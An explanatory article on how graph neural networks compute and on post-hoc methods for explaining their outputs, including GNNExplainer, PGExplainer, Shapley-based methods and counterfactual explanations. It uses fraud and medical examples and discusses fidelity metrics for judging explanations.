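# Interpretability of graph neural networks in high-stakes decisions: explaining the output or inspecting the model

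## What does a graph neural network compute, and why are its decisions hard to explain?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Like any neural network, a GNN is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of known examples. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Financial firms use them to look for fraud among accounts that trade with one another, and medical researchers use them to search for new drugs. Nobody writes down the rule a GNN uses to reach its output. Interpretability research tries to recover that rule, or at least to identify the part of the graph that mattered in a given case. Researchers disagree over how much of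 this information a doctor or an official needs before acting on the output.

### Nodes, edges and features

A hospital could turn its records into a graph in which every patient, diagnosis and drug is a node. Edges connect each patient to their diagnoses and prescribed drugs. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as age and blood results for a patient or chemical properties for a drug. A GNN might use this graph to estimate whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, or whether two drugs interact badly.

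In a graph of payments, the nodes are accounts, the edges are transfers, and the features might include an account's age and the sums that usually pass through it. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for comparing explanation methods, includes a case study on explaining fraud in transaction graphs from the online marketplace eBay. An account holder has little control over her position in such a graph, since anyone who pays her adds an edge.

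### Message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of a single scheme, in which every node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. One round of this message passing has two steps:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_u^t, h_v^t, e_{uv})$$

$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t(h_v^t, m_v)$$

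Here $v$ is a node, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $u$ is any one of those neighbours. The list of numbers that node $v$ holds after $t$ rounds is $h_v^t$, and $h_v^0$ is the node's features. The features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the type of a chemical bond or the amount of a payment, are $e_{uv}$. The message function $M_t$ computes a message from $u$ to $v$ using $h_v^t$, $h_u^t$ and $e_{uv}$, and $m_v$ is the sum of the messages from all neighbours. The update function $U_t$ then combines $m_v$ with $h_v^t$. Training determines both functions. Each round is one layer of the network, and $T$ is the number of rounds.

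In Thomas Kipf and Max Welling's graph convolutional network, a widely used version, the message from neighbour $u$ to node $v$ is $u$'s list of numbers divided by $\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where $\deg$ counts a node's edges. A neighbour with thousands of edges therefore sends a weaker message than a neighbour with three. The update multiplies the sum of the messages by a table of trained weights and sets negative results to zero.

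In a simple example, each account holds one number, the share of its payments that customers have disputed. Each round replaces this number with the average of the account's own value and the mean value of its neighbours, the accounts it trades with. An account at 0.1 with two neighbours at 0.9 and 0.5 moves to 0.4 after one round, although its holder has done nothing new. Real networks hold many numbers per node and learn a less transparent rule, but a node's values still change because of its neighbours.

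After the last round the network still has to turn the nodes' numbers into a prediction. For a single node, a final layer converts $h_v^T$ into scores for the possible labels, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". For an edge, the network combines the final numbers of the two end nodes into a score for whether the link exists, for instance whether one drug interferes with another. A prediction about a whole graph needs a readout function $R$, which takes in all the nodes at once:

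$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\})$$

The result $\hat{y}$ must not depend on the order in which the program lists the nodes of the graph $G$, because a graph has no first or last node. Adding up the nodes' numbers satisfies this condition. *Comprehensive evaluation of deep and graph learning on drug-drug interactions prediction* (2023) describes the procedure for drug molecules, in which the atoms exchange messages for $T$ steps and the readout condenses the atoms' numbers into one list for the molecule.

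### How fast the evidence grows

One layer lets a node draw on its direct neighbours. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours, because the first layer has already combined each neighbour's numbers with those of its own neighbours. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the smallest set of nodes needed to compute a node's output its receptive field. Suppose everyone in a social network has 20 contacts and no contacts overlap. One layer then draws on 20 other people. Each of them has 19 contacts besides the original person, so a second layer adds 20 × 19 = 380 people, for a total of 400. A third layer adds 380 × 19 = 7,220, for a total of 7,620.

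*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) gives a general ceiling for a network of $L$ layers on a graph in which no node has more than $K$ neighbours:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L} K^l = \frac{K^{L+1}-1}{K-1}$$

With 20 neighbours per node and three layers, the upper limit is 8,421 nodes. This is somewhat above the true count because the formula does not subtract the links that lead back towards the start. Real contacts overlap, which lowers the number, but hubs raise it because one payment to an electricity company puts every customer of that company two steps away.

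Most of these people probably have little effect on any one output. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) offers evidence that a node's influence decays with distance, much as earlier work had found for pixels in image networks. But an investigator can learn from the number of layers only who could have affected the output, and a distant record can still do damage. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* that social network users sometimes enter false profile details to protect their privacy, and that message passing spreads these errors to their neighbours. A wrong score may therefore come from an error in the record of someone the affected person has never met.

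### Why a graph is harder to explain than a table

A lender that scores applicants from a table has one row per person and the same columns for everyone, so an explanation such as "Your income lowered the score" has a clear meaning even if it is false. Graphs lack this fixed layout because nodes can have different numbers of neighbours. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) stress in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that nodes and edges contribute to a prediction together. A neighbour's features affect the prediction only when a path carries them, and the path has no effect of its own, so scoring each feature and edge separately can miss the combination that produced the prediction. Edges are also either present or absent, which makes them harder to test by small changes. A researcher can dim a pixel by half and measure the effect, but half a chemical bond has no obvious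 meaning. The explanations are also harder to check, since anyone can judge whether the highlighted part of a photograph shows a dog, but judging the highlighted part of a molecule requires a chemist, and even the chemist may not know whether it is the right part.

A graph often contains more than one piece of evidence for the same label. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. A carbon ring with an NH₂ group and a carbon ring with an NO₂ group are both valid explanations for the label, and a trained network may rely on one of the two or on something else. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, 2021) examined a popular artificial test in which the expected explanation is a "house", a square of four nodes with a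 fifth node forming a triangular roof. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone.

When a graph contains redundant evidence, an explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. An explanation is *sufficient* if the output stays the same when everything else in the graph changes, and *necessary* if the output changes when the explanation is removed. Suppose that a network flags an account because it has paid two known fraudsters, and that either payment would have been enough. Each payment is then sufficient but not necessary. If the bank names only one of them, the customer can prove that this payment was a mistake and still be flagged. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary. In this example, only the two payments together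 meet that standard.

A GNN sometimes bases its decision on the absence of a pattern. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a GNN built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. On a task with two labels, "house" and "cycle", this network learned to recognize houses and labelled everything else a cycle. No node or edge served as evidence for the label "cycle", so an explanation method that highlights some will mislead. A fraud detector behaves the same way if it clears every account in which it finds no warning sign.

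Another difficulty with deleting part of the graph and watching the output is that the altered graph may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Removing a bond from a molecule, for example, can leave an atom with an impossible number of bonds. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from the house test. Their network correctly classified a full graph as "house", but when they fed it only the house, the probability of that label was 0.21. A different fragment, which carried less of the relevant information, scored 0.70, so the experiment would have picked the wrong fragment. This is one graph, chosen as an illustration, but *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared the network's internal representations of whole and cut graphs and found clear shifts,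 both for the true explanations and for what remained without them. A surprising output after a deletion may therefore result from the unfamiliar input and reveal little about how the network classified the original graph.

### Four approaches and two standards

Researchers have tried four ways to make the decisions of GNNs intelligible.

- A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a finished model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might list the ten edges that mattered most for one patient.
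- A *self-explaining network* is a GNN that first selects a part of the graph as its explanation and then predicts from that part.
- A *readable model* is one whose whole calculation is simple enough for a person to follow. The decision-tree network above is an attempt at this.
- *Internal inspection* is the study of a trained network's neurons, directions and weights to find out how it computes its output. A direction, in this context, is a particular combination of the numbers that a layer holds.

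The literature uses "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if it can itself provide reasons that people understand, and "explainable" if it is a black box that needs a post-hoc method. They acknowledge that other authors treat the two words as synonyms. Khan and Mobaraki, in *Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, contrast post-hoc methods with "intrinsic" ones, which build the explanation into the structure of the network.

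Two standards for explanations are in common use. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model used, and *plausibility* is the degree to which it matches what people expect. Suppose a network's risk score for kidney failure depends on which ward ordered the blood test. An explanation that highlights the patient's diabetes would satisfy most doctors but be wrong about the network, while a faithful one would look like a malfunction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against grading an explanation by its agreement with the expected answer when the network may have learned another way to predict the label. Faithfulness alone is too easy to achieve, however. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the entire input is also a faithful explanation, and people find short ones easier to use.

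### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Why a network predicted that a drug treats a disease is a different question from why the drug treats the disease. Amara and colleagues make the user choose between explaining the model, which means accounting for the label it predicted, and explaining the phenomenon, which means accounting for the true label. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for graphs of facts, aims to explain the phenomenon by looking for patterns that underlie true relationships. In both works, the scores come from running a trained network on part of the graph, so even an explanation of the phenomenon depends on the model.

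Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this view cannot by itself show how the world works, however good the model and the explanation become. They describe a chain, $f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$, in which the model $h^*$ approximates the phenomenon $f$ and the explanation $g^*$ approximates the model. Reliability is agreement between the model's predictions and the phenomenon's outcomes. Faithfulness is agreement between the explanation and the model. Neither measure tests whether the model has found the mechanism behind the outcomes, so a model that has found it and one that has found a dependable correlate can both score perfectly. The argument also applies to internal inspection, since even a perfect account of a network's internal workings describes the network rather than the phenomenon.

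One reply is that a reliable model gives good reason to believe its outputs even if nobody knows why it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about mechanism. They also allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, provided it is supported by independent theory, comparison with better-understood systems or an experiment. Their argument is conceptual and concerns scientific models in general, but it applies to GNNs with little adjustment. Suppose a network ranks drugs highly when their target protein has many edges, and proteins have many edges mainly because laboratories have studied them heavily. A faithful explanation would identify the protein, but a biologist would be mistaken to read it as a mechanism.

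A customer who contests a frozen account needs to know what information the model used, not why people commit fraud. A doctor also needs to know what would lower a patient's risk. An explanation can correctly report that low potassium raised the patient's risk score, but correcting the potassium might not lower the risk.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Agarwal and colleagues list criminal justice, molecular chemistry and biological networks as high-stakes applications of GNNs, but the field is only a rough guide to the stakes. A decision is high-stakes when an error can do serious and lasting damage to someone's health, liberty, income or standing. The danger grows when nobody checks the output before acting on it, or when the person affected has no practical way to object. Ranking molecules for a chemist falls within one of the listed fields, but a wrong rank may waste no more than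 a laboratory test. A bank may respond to the same fraud score by phoning the customer or by freezing the account on the day the rent is due.

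## How do methods that explain a finished model work?

Post-hoc methods leave the trained network unchanged. They alter its input or trace its calculation backwards to work out which nodes, edges or features mattered. Most methods in current use build on a handful of designs from 2019 to 2022, which borrowed heavily from earlier work on image classifiers. Some methods only need to run the network on altered graphs. Others also need its weights and internal values, which a company selling the network may not release.

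### Gradients and activation maps

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly. Training a network already requires gradients of the error with respect to the weights, and the same procedure, backpropagation, can compute gradients of a fraud score with respect to the input. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the researcher adds a weight $\omega_{ij}$, sets it to 1 and calculates

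$$\mathrm{GRAD}_v(i,j) = \frac{\partial \Phi(v;G)}{\partial \omega_{ij}}$$

where $\Phi(v;G)$ is the network's output for node $v$ in graph $G$. A large gradient means that slightly weakening the link would noticeably change the score. One run forwards and one backwards give a number for every edge, so this is among the cheapest explanations available, but it requires access to the weights.

Yuan and colleagues describe two early gradient methods. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, which discards its sign, so a payment that lowers the fraud score can rank as high as one that raises it. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network. Both are affected by saturation, in which the output barely responds to any small change and every gradient is close to zero. Many networks turn a raw score into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function, whose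 slope is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so gradients of the probability shrink about 250-fold on very confident predictions. Taking the gradient of the raw score avoids this shrinkage, though earlier layers can saturate too.

Activation maps use the numbers that the nodes hold after the last round of message passing. Class activation mapping (CAM) works only if the network averages these numbers over all $n$ nodes and passes the average through a single layer of weights. The score for label $c$ is then a sum with one term per node:

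$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\sum_k w_k^c\, h_{v,k}$$

Here $h_{v,k}$ is the $k$-th final number of node $v$, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for label $c$. The inner sum is the node's importance. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with averaged gradients, so it also works on networks without this final structure. Both methods score nodes, but Yuan and colleagues note that neither can explain the label of a single node, so they can't be used to explain why an account was flagged. Both also assume that a node's final numbers reflect the importance of that node's input. But those numbers also contain information from other nodes, so an atom may score highly because of its neighbours.

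A simpler approach, called occlusion, is to delete an edge and run the network again:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(i,j) = \Phi(v;G) - \Phi(v;G \setminus (i,j))$$

Occlusion needs no access to the weights. It returns the effect of a complete deletion and costs one extra run per edge.

### GNNExplainer: learning a mask for one prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced *GNNExplainer*, which they describe as the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN. They argued that gradients work poorly on graphs because an edge is either present or absent, and a gradient can be very large over a very small interval. They also rejected the attention weights that some GNNs compute for each edge, because an edge's weight is the same for every node's prediction.

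GNNExplainer returns a small subgraph $G_S$ and a short list of features $X_S$ that together preserve as much information as possible about the network's prediction $Y$. Ying and colleagues express this as mutual information:

$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when the network gives each a probability of 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90% and 10%, and zero at 100% and 0%. The first term is constant because the network is fixed, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the network's prediction has the lowest entropy. But a low-entropy prediction can favor the wrong label. To explain a particular label, Ying and colleagues therefore minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label.

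Trying every subgraph is impossible in practice, since a neighbourhood with only 20 edges has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, sets of edges to test. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the messages along that edge. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the objective in its usual form as

$$\min_\Omega \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Y_v, \Phi(v;G_S(\Omega))\big) + \alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

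$\Omega$ is the set of mask values and CE is the cross-entropy. The second term is the sum of the mask values, so it penalizes large explanations. The third term is highest when mask values are near 0.5, so it pushes them towards 0 or 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these penalties. The program starts with random mask values, then repeatedly runs the network on the masked graph and uses gradients to adjust the values. Finally, it drops the edges with low values.

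A second mask selects features. Setting a feature to zero is a poor test of its importance, because the feature may already be zero. For example, an account may have a low score because it has no disputed payments, but setting that feature to zero would not change the score. Ying and colleagues therefore replace masked features with values drawn at random from the data.

The method applies to node labels, links and whole graphs, but it needs gradients through the network and a new optimization for every prediction. In one experiment, He and colleagues used 100 rounds of adjustment per case. At that rate, explaining 10,000 flagged accounts would take a million forward and backward passes through the network. The derivation assumes a convex objective, one with no misleading local minima. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for neural networks, but they report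 that the procedure often finds good explanations anyway.

The main evidence for GNNExplainer comes from artificial graphs in which Ying and colleagues had planted patterns such as houses and grids. It recovered the planted edges more accurately than gradients or attention weights did, by 17.1% on average and 43.0% on the hardest task. The user sets the size of the explanation, and in these tests Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the planted pattern, which nobody knows for a real account. In question-and-answer threads from Reddit, the method highlighted two or three users connected to many others, which fits a few experts answering many questions.

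Yuan and colleagues point out that any soft mask can add meaning or noise to the input through values other than 0 or 1, since the network may never have seen a half-strength edge in training.

### What the mask adds to the gradient

Later researchers adopted much of this design. He et al. list several methods that reuse the mutual-information objective, including GSAT, a self-explaining network. They also asked how much a GNNExplainer mask differs from the simple gradient it was meant to improve on.

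They first proved a result for a network with a single linear layer, where the raw score is the sum of one contribution per neighbour. Suppose three neighbours contribute +5, +0.1 and −3 to the fraud score. The network is most certain of the label "fraud" when the first two edges are present and the third is absent. The best mask under the mutual-information objective therefore keeps every edge with a positive contribution and no others. It treats the +5 and +0.1 edges alike, although one contributes fifty times as much as the other.

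A second proof applies to each edge separately in deeper networks with two possible labels. If an edge's gradient stays positive for every weight between 0 and 1, the best mask value is 1, because strengthening the edge always raises the score. If the gradient stays negative, the best value is 0. The size penalty also pushes irrelevant edges to 0, so the mask does not distinguish a neighbour that counted in the customer's favour from one that had no effect. To find the evidence against the original label, He and colleagues suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as the target.

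Their experiments compared GNNExplainer with a crude rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The average similarity was 0.998 for a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and 0.847 for a four-layer network that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. On node-classification data from real citation and website networks, few gradients changed sign as the edge weight varied, so the condition of the second proof mostly held. When the task was to label whole graphs, almost all the gradients changed sign, so the proof does not apply. He and colleagues still found similar masks on the whole-graph tasks and suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties may be the reason.

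They also compared gradients with occlusion. In a linear network, the gradient of an edge within one layer equals the effect of deleting the edge from that layer alone. The two can differ when the same edge acts in several layers. Suppose information travels from a node to its neighbour and back over a link with a single weight $\omega$. The contribution is proportional to $\omega^2$, so at $\omega = 1$ the gradient is twice the effect of deletion.

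Scoring edges layer by layer can also identify the route information took to reach a node. On the infection task, an exact search designed by He and colleagues recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for an existing method that approximates the scores.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs mostly concern linear networks with two labels and consider each edge separately. The experiments extend the pattern to other networks but do not show that it always holds. Still, an auditor who runs both gradients and GNNExplainer should be careful about treating their agreement as independent confirmation, because GNNExplainer follows the gradients when it adjusts its mask.

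### PGExplainer: one network that explains many cases

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, addressed the cost of optimizing a new mask for every case. Their method, PGExplainer, trains a second neural network to produce the masks. For each edge, this explainer network takes the final numbers $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN computed for the two end nodes. When the prediction concerns a particular node $v$, it also takes $z_v$, since an edge may matter for one account and not for another:

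$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

MLP is a standard neural network with several layers, and $\omega_{ij}$ here is a score that can take any value. A sigmoid converts it into the probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer samples edges according to these probabilities, runs the GNN on the sampled graph and compares the result with the GNN's original prediction. The sampling has to be smooth enough for gradients to pass through it, so each edge receives the weight

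$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how close the weight comes to a clean 0 or 1. The explainer trains on many cases at once, with the same weights for all of them.

Once trained, PGExplainer scores the edges of a new case without further optimization. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. This figure excludes the time to train PGExplainer, so the speedup matters most to an institution with many cases to explain. The method needs the GNN's internal numbers, and training the explainer also requires gradients through all of the GNN's layers. It scores only edges. Luo and colleagues left out features because, they said, existing methods for ordinary networks already handle them.

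An explainer shared across cases learns from its training set, so an account unlike any in that set may receive an explanation that suits more typical accounts. Luo and colleagues see the sharing as a strength that gives the method a global view of the model. Their tests support this for artificial graphs in which every member of a class contains the same pattern, but transaction graphs are rarely so regular.

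Luo and colleagues report accuracy gains over the best earlier method of up to 24.7% on whole graphs and 13.0% on nodes. One of their comparisons shows how much such results depend on which explanation is counted as correct. On the MUTAG molecules, Ying and colleagues counted the carbon ring as part of the correct explanation and credited GNNExplainer with finding it. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they treated the rings as background and counted it against GNNExplainer when its explanations included them.

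### Shapley values and SubgraphX

Occlusion and gradients measure the effect of changing one edge while the others stay in place. Shapley values measure the effect of an edge in the presence of every possible combination of the others. The idea comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula used by SHAP, a popular explanation method for tables:

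$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all players, which in a graph may be edges, nodes or features. $S$ is any group of players without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only that group is present. The bracket is the change in output when $j$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding $j$, taken over all possible orders.

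This division has four properties. The values add up to the difference between the output with all players and the output with none. Two players with identical effects receive equal values, and a player that never changes the output receives zero. When two models are added together, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two models.

Computing Shapley values requires only running the network, but the number of runs doubles with each added player. Exact calculation is far out of reach for a person with 400 contacts within two steps, so programs sample some of the combinations. FastSHAP, which Popoola and Sheppard describe, trains a network to estimate the values directly, much as PGExplainer does for masks. The user must also decide how to represent an absent player. SHAP averages the output over plausible values of the missing features. A graph method may instead delete an edge,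 which raises the problem of unfamiliar graphs again.

A list of high-scoring edges can be hard to read if the edges are scattered across the graph. SubgraphX, a method published in 2021, returns one connected subgraph. It starts from the whole graph and removes nodes step by step. To choose which nodes to remove, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries many sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. It scores each candidate by estimating a Shapley value, with the whole subgraph as one player and the surrounding nodes as the others. Scoring the subgraph as a unit suits nodes that matter only in combination. SubgraphX needs no gradients, but it has to run the network many times for every candidate, so a single explanation can take far longer than computing a gradient.

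### CF-GNNExplainer: what would change the output

GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve a prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, by Ana Lucic and colleagues, looks for edges whose removal would change it. Its result is a counterfactual explanation, a smallest change to the input that would change the output. The method learns a mask by minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_{\text{dist}}$$

The first term pushes the network's prediction away from its current label and becomes zero once the label has changed. The second term counts the deleted edges, and $\beta$ sets the weight of each deletion. At each step, the program turns the mask into actual deletions, reruns the network and keeps the smallest set of deletions that has changed the label.

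Like GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer needs gradients and a separate optimization for each node. It returns a list of edges, but it may miss a smaller set that would also change the label, and it may find none if no deletion it tries changes the label. Because it considers only deletions, it cannot identify cases where adding a link or correcting a feature would change the label. A person may also be unable to act on the result, since a customer cannot undo a payment that someone else made to her last year. A bank that shows her the list may reveal private information about the people on it.

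### One flagged account, four correct answers

For example, a network might output 1 to flag an account if any neighbour is a known fraudster, and 0 otherwise. An account might have three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, of which only $a$ and $b$ are known fraudsters.

| Question about the three edges | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if one edge disappears? | $a$: 0, $b$: 0, $c$: 0 |
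| What does each edge add on average, over all orders of arrival? | $a$: 1/2, $b$: 1/2, $c$: 0 |
| What is the smallest set of edges that is enough for a flag? | $a$ alone, or $b$ alone |
| What is the smallest set of edges to delete so that the flag disappears? | $a$ and $b$ together |

Occlusion gives zeros because the account keeps at least one fraudulent neighbour after any single deletion. An unflagged account with three innocent neighbours would receive the same three zeros.

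The Shapley value of $a$ is a weighted average of how much $a$ adds to the output in four cases. If neither $b$ nor $c$ is present, adding $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and this case has weight 1/3. If only $c$ is present, $a$ again adds 1, with weight 1/6. If $b$ is present, with or without $c$, $a$ adds nothing. The Shapley value of $a$ is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, which never changes the output.

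GNNExplainer's size penalty favours keeping only one of the two edges, and the mask's random starting values may determine which one. Two runs could then produce explanations that point to different people for the same flag. CF-GNNExplainer returns both edges if its optimization succeeds.

The gradient depends on how the network carries out the rule. Suppose it counts the fraudulent neighbours and caps the result at 1. The count is 2 here, so slightly weakening an edge leaves the result at 1, and both gradients are zero. A network that passes the count through a steep sigmoid would flag the same accounts but give $a$ and $b$ small positive gradients. Two networks with identical decisions can therefore have different gradients, whereas the answers in the table depend only on the decisions.

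All four answers are correct. Explanation methods often disagree because they answer different questions, so disagreement alone does not show that one has failed. Disagreement is evidence of failure when two methods answer the same question, or when a direct test refutes one method's result. For example, if a program reported that deleting $a$ alone would lift the flag, running the network once without $a$ would prove it wrong.

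The right explanation depends on the user. A customer who wants the flag removed needs the counterfactual, which includes both payments. An investigator who wants to know whether $c$ contributed can use the Shapley value. Occlusion would mislead both of them, although it would correctly show a bank that the decision does not depend on any single record.

### Explaining a whole class

None of these answers gives the rule that the network follows. A global explanation is an attempt to give that rule by describing when the network assigns a given label to any node. Ying and colleagues tried this early on by aligning the subgraphs from several explanations and taking their median, but matching graphs this way is computationally hard. Another early method, XGNN, generates graph patterns that produce a high score for a label. Yuan and colleagues warn that such patterns may not exist in the real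 world.

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, replaced the search for repeated subgraphs with representative nodes and written rules, because subgraphs rarely repeat exactly in large graphs whose nodes carry many features. Their method compares nodes by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the GNN computes for them. For every node in a sample, it finds the five nearest nodes with the same predicted label. A node that is among the nearest five for many others is a good representative, or exemplar. The program repeatedly adds the exemplar that covers the most uncovered nodes, until it reaches 95% coverage. For a fixed number of exemplars, this procedure guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

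A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives descriptions of nodes inside and outside the exemplar's group. Each description contains the node's features and the mix of labels that the GNN predicted for the surrounding nodes. The language model writes a short Python function to separate the two groups, then revises the function for up to five rounds, using a list of its mistakes each time. It also translates the function into plain English. A node satisfies the rule for a class if it satisfies the rule for at least one of the class's exemplars. The method needs the GNN's embeddings and predictions, and does most of its computation once per class instead of once per node.

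On eight datasets, GnnXemplar's rules agreed with the GNN's predictions on between 78% and 93% of test nodes. Older global methods, adapted from whole-graph tasks, scored between 22% and 56% where they produced a usable result. GnnXemplar's weakest result, on links between Wikipedia articles, came from a rule that was almost always right when it applied but missed 42% of the articles the GNN had given that label. Many rules also refer to the labels of neighbouring nodes, which are themselves predictions of the GNN, so a rule such as "most of its neighbours are inactive" explains one prediction partly by others. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that working from the embeddings does not reveal the network's detailed mechanism.

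The rules can still expose a model's mistake. In a graph of users of the question-and-answer site Yandex Q, inactive users connect mainly to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for "inactive" described users surrounded by other inactive users. When Armgaan and colleagues examined the predictions, they found that the rule correctly described the GNN, which was wrongly labelling the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive.

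Armgaan and colleagues also tested whether people prefer such rules to pictures of subgraphs. They recruited 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, each pair with one written and one drawn, and chose the one they thought better conveyed the model's reasoning. The researchers removed information about features from the written versions to keep the content comparable. Participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the picture. The preference was statistically significant on four of the five questions. On the remaining question, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple picture, 36 people preferred the text and 24 preferred the picture ($p = 0.0775$).

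The study measured participants' preferences, and its instructions said there were no right or wrong answers. It did not test whether readers of the text could predict the network's next decision or notice a faulty rule. It also did not include doctors, bank staff or customers, who would have to use such explanations without training in machine learning.

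## How can one tell whether an explanation matches what the model did?

Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to the network, mostly by altering the graph and running the network again. They cannot compare the explanation with the network's real reasons because nobody has a list of those. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explanation method of the same name, likens collecting such a list to asking the trained model what it was thinking. Readers' preferences cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either, because people can find a false explanation clear and convincing.

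### Deleting the explanation, and deleting everything else

The two most common scores are called Fid+ and Fid−. Fid+ is the drop in the network's output after deleting the explanation from the graph, and Fid− is the drop after deleting everything except the explanation:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S) \qquad\quad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(G_S)$$

Here $f(G)$ is the probability the network assigns to its original label for the graph $G$, and $G_S$ is the explanation. A high Fid+ suggests that the explanation is necessary, and a low Fid− suggests that it is sufficient. Researchers usually report averages over many cases.

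Suppose a network gives an account a fraud probability of 0.90, and an explanation picks out four payments. Without those payments the probability falls to 0.30, so Fid+ is 0.60. With only those payments it is 0.85, so Fid− is 0.05. Amara and colleagues combine the two in a characterisation score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. With equal weights it is

$$\text{charact} = \frac{2 \times \text{Fid}_+ \times (1-\text{Fid}_-)}{\text{Fid}_+ + (1-\text{Fid}_-)} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 + 0.95} \approx 0.74$$

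Other researchers combine the scores differently. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, use the ordinary average of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which would be 0.775 here. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, subtract Fid− from Fid+, which would give 0.55.

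The choice matters most when the graph contains redundant evidence. Suppose again that either of two payments to known fraudsters is enough for a flag. An explanation that includes only one of these payments is sufficient but not necessary, so its Fid− and Fid+ are both 0. Its characterisation score is then 0, the same as for an explanation that includes only an irrelevant payment. The ordinary average would be 0.5 for the first explanation and close to 0 for the second.

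Scores from different cases are also hard to compare, since Fid+ cannot exceed the original output. If the network had given the account a probability of 0.55, a perfect explanation would score 2 × 0.55 × 1 / 1.55, or about 0.71, which is lower than the score for the imperfect explanation of the confident prediction.

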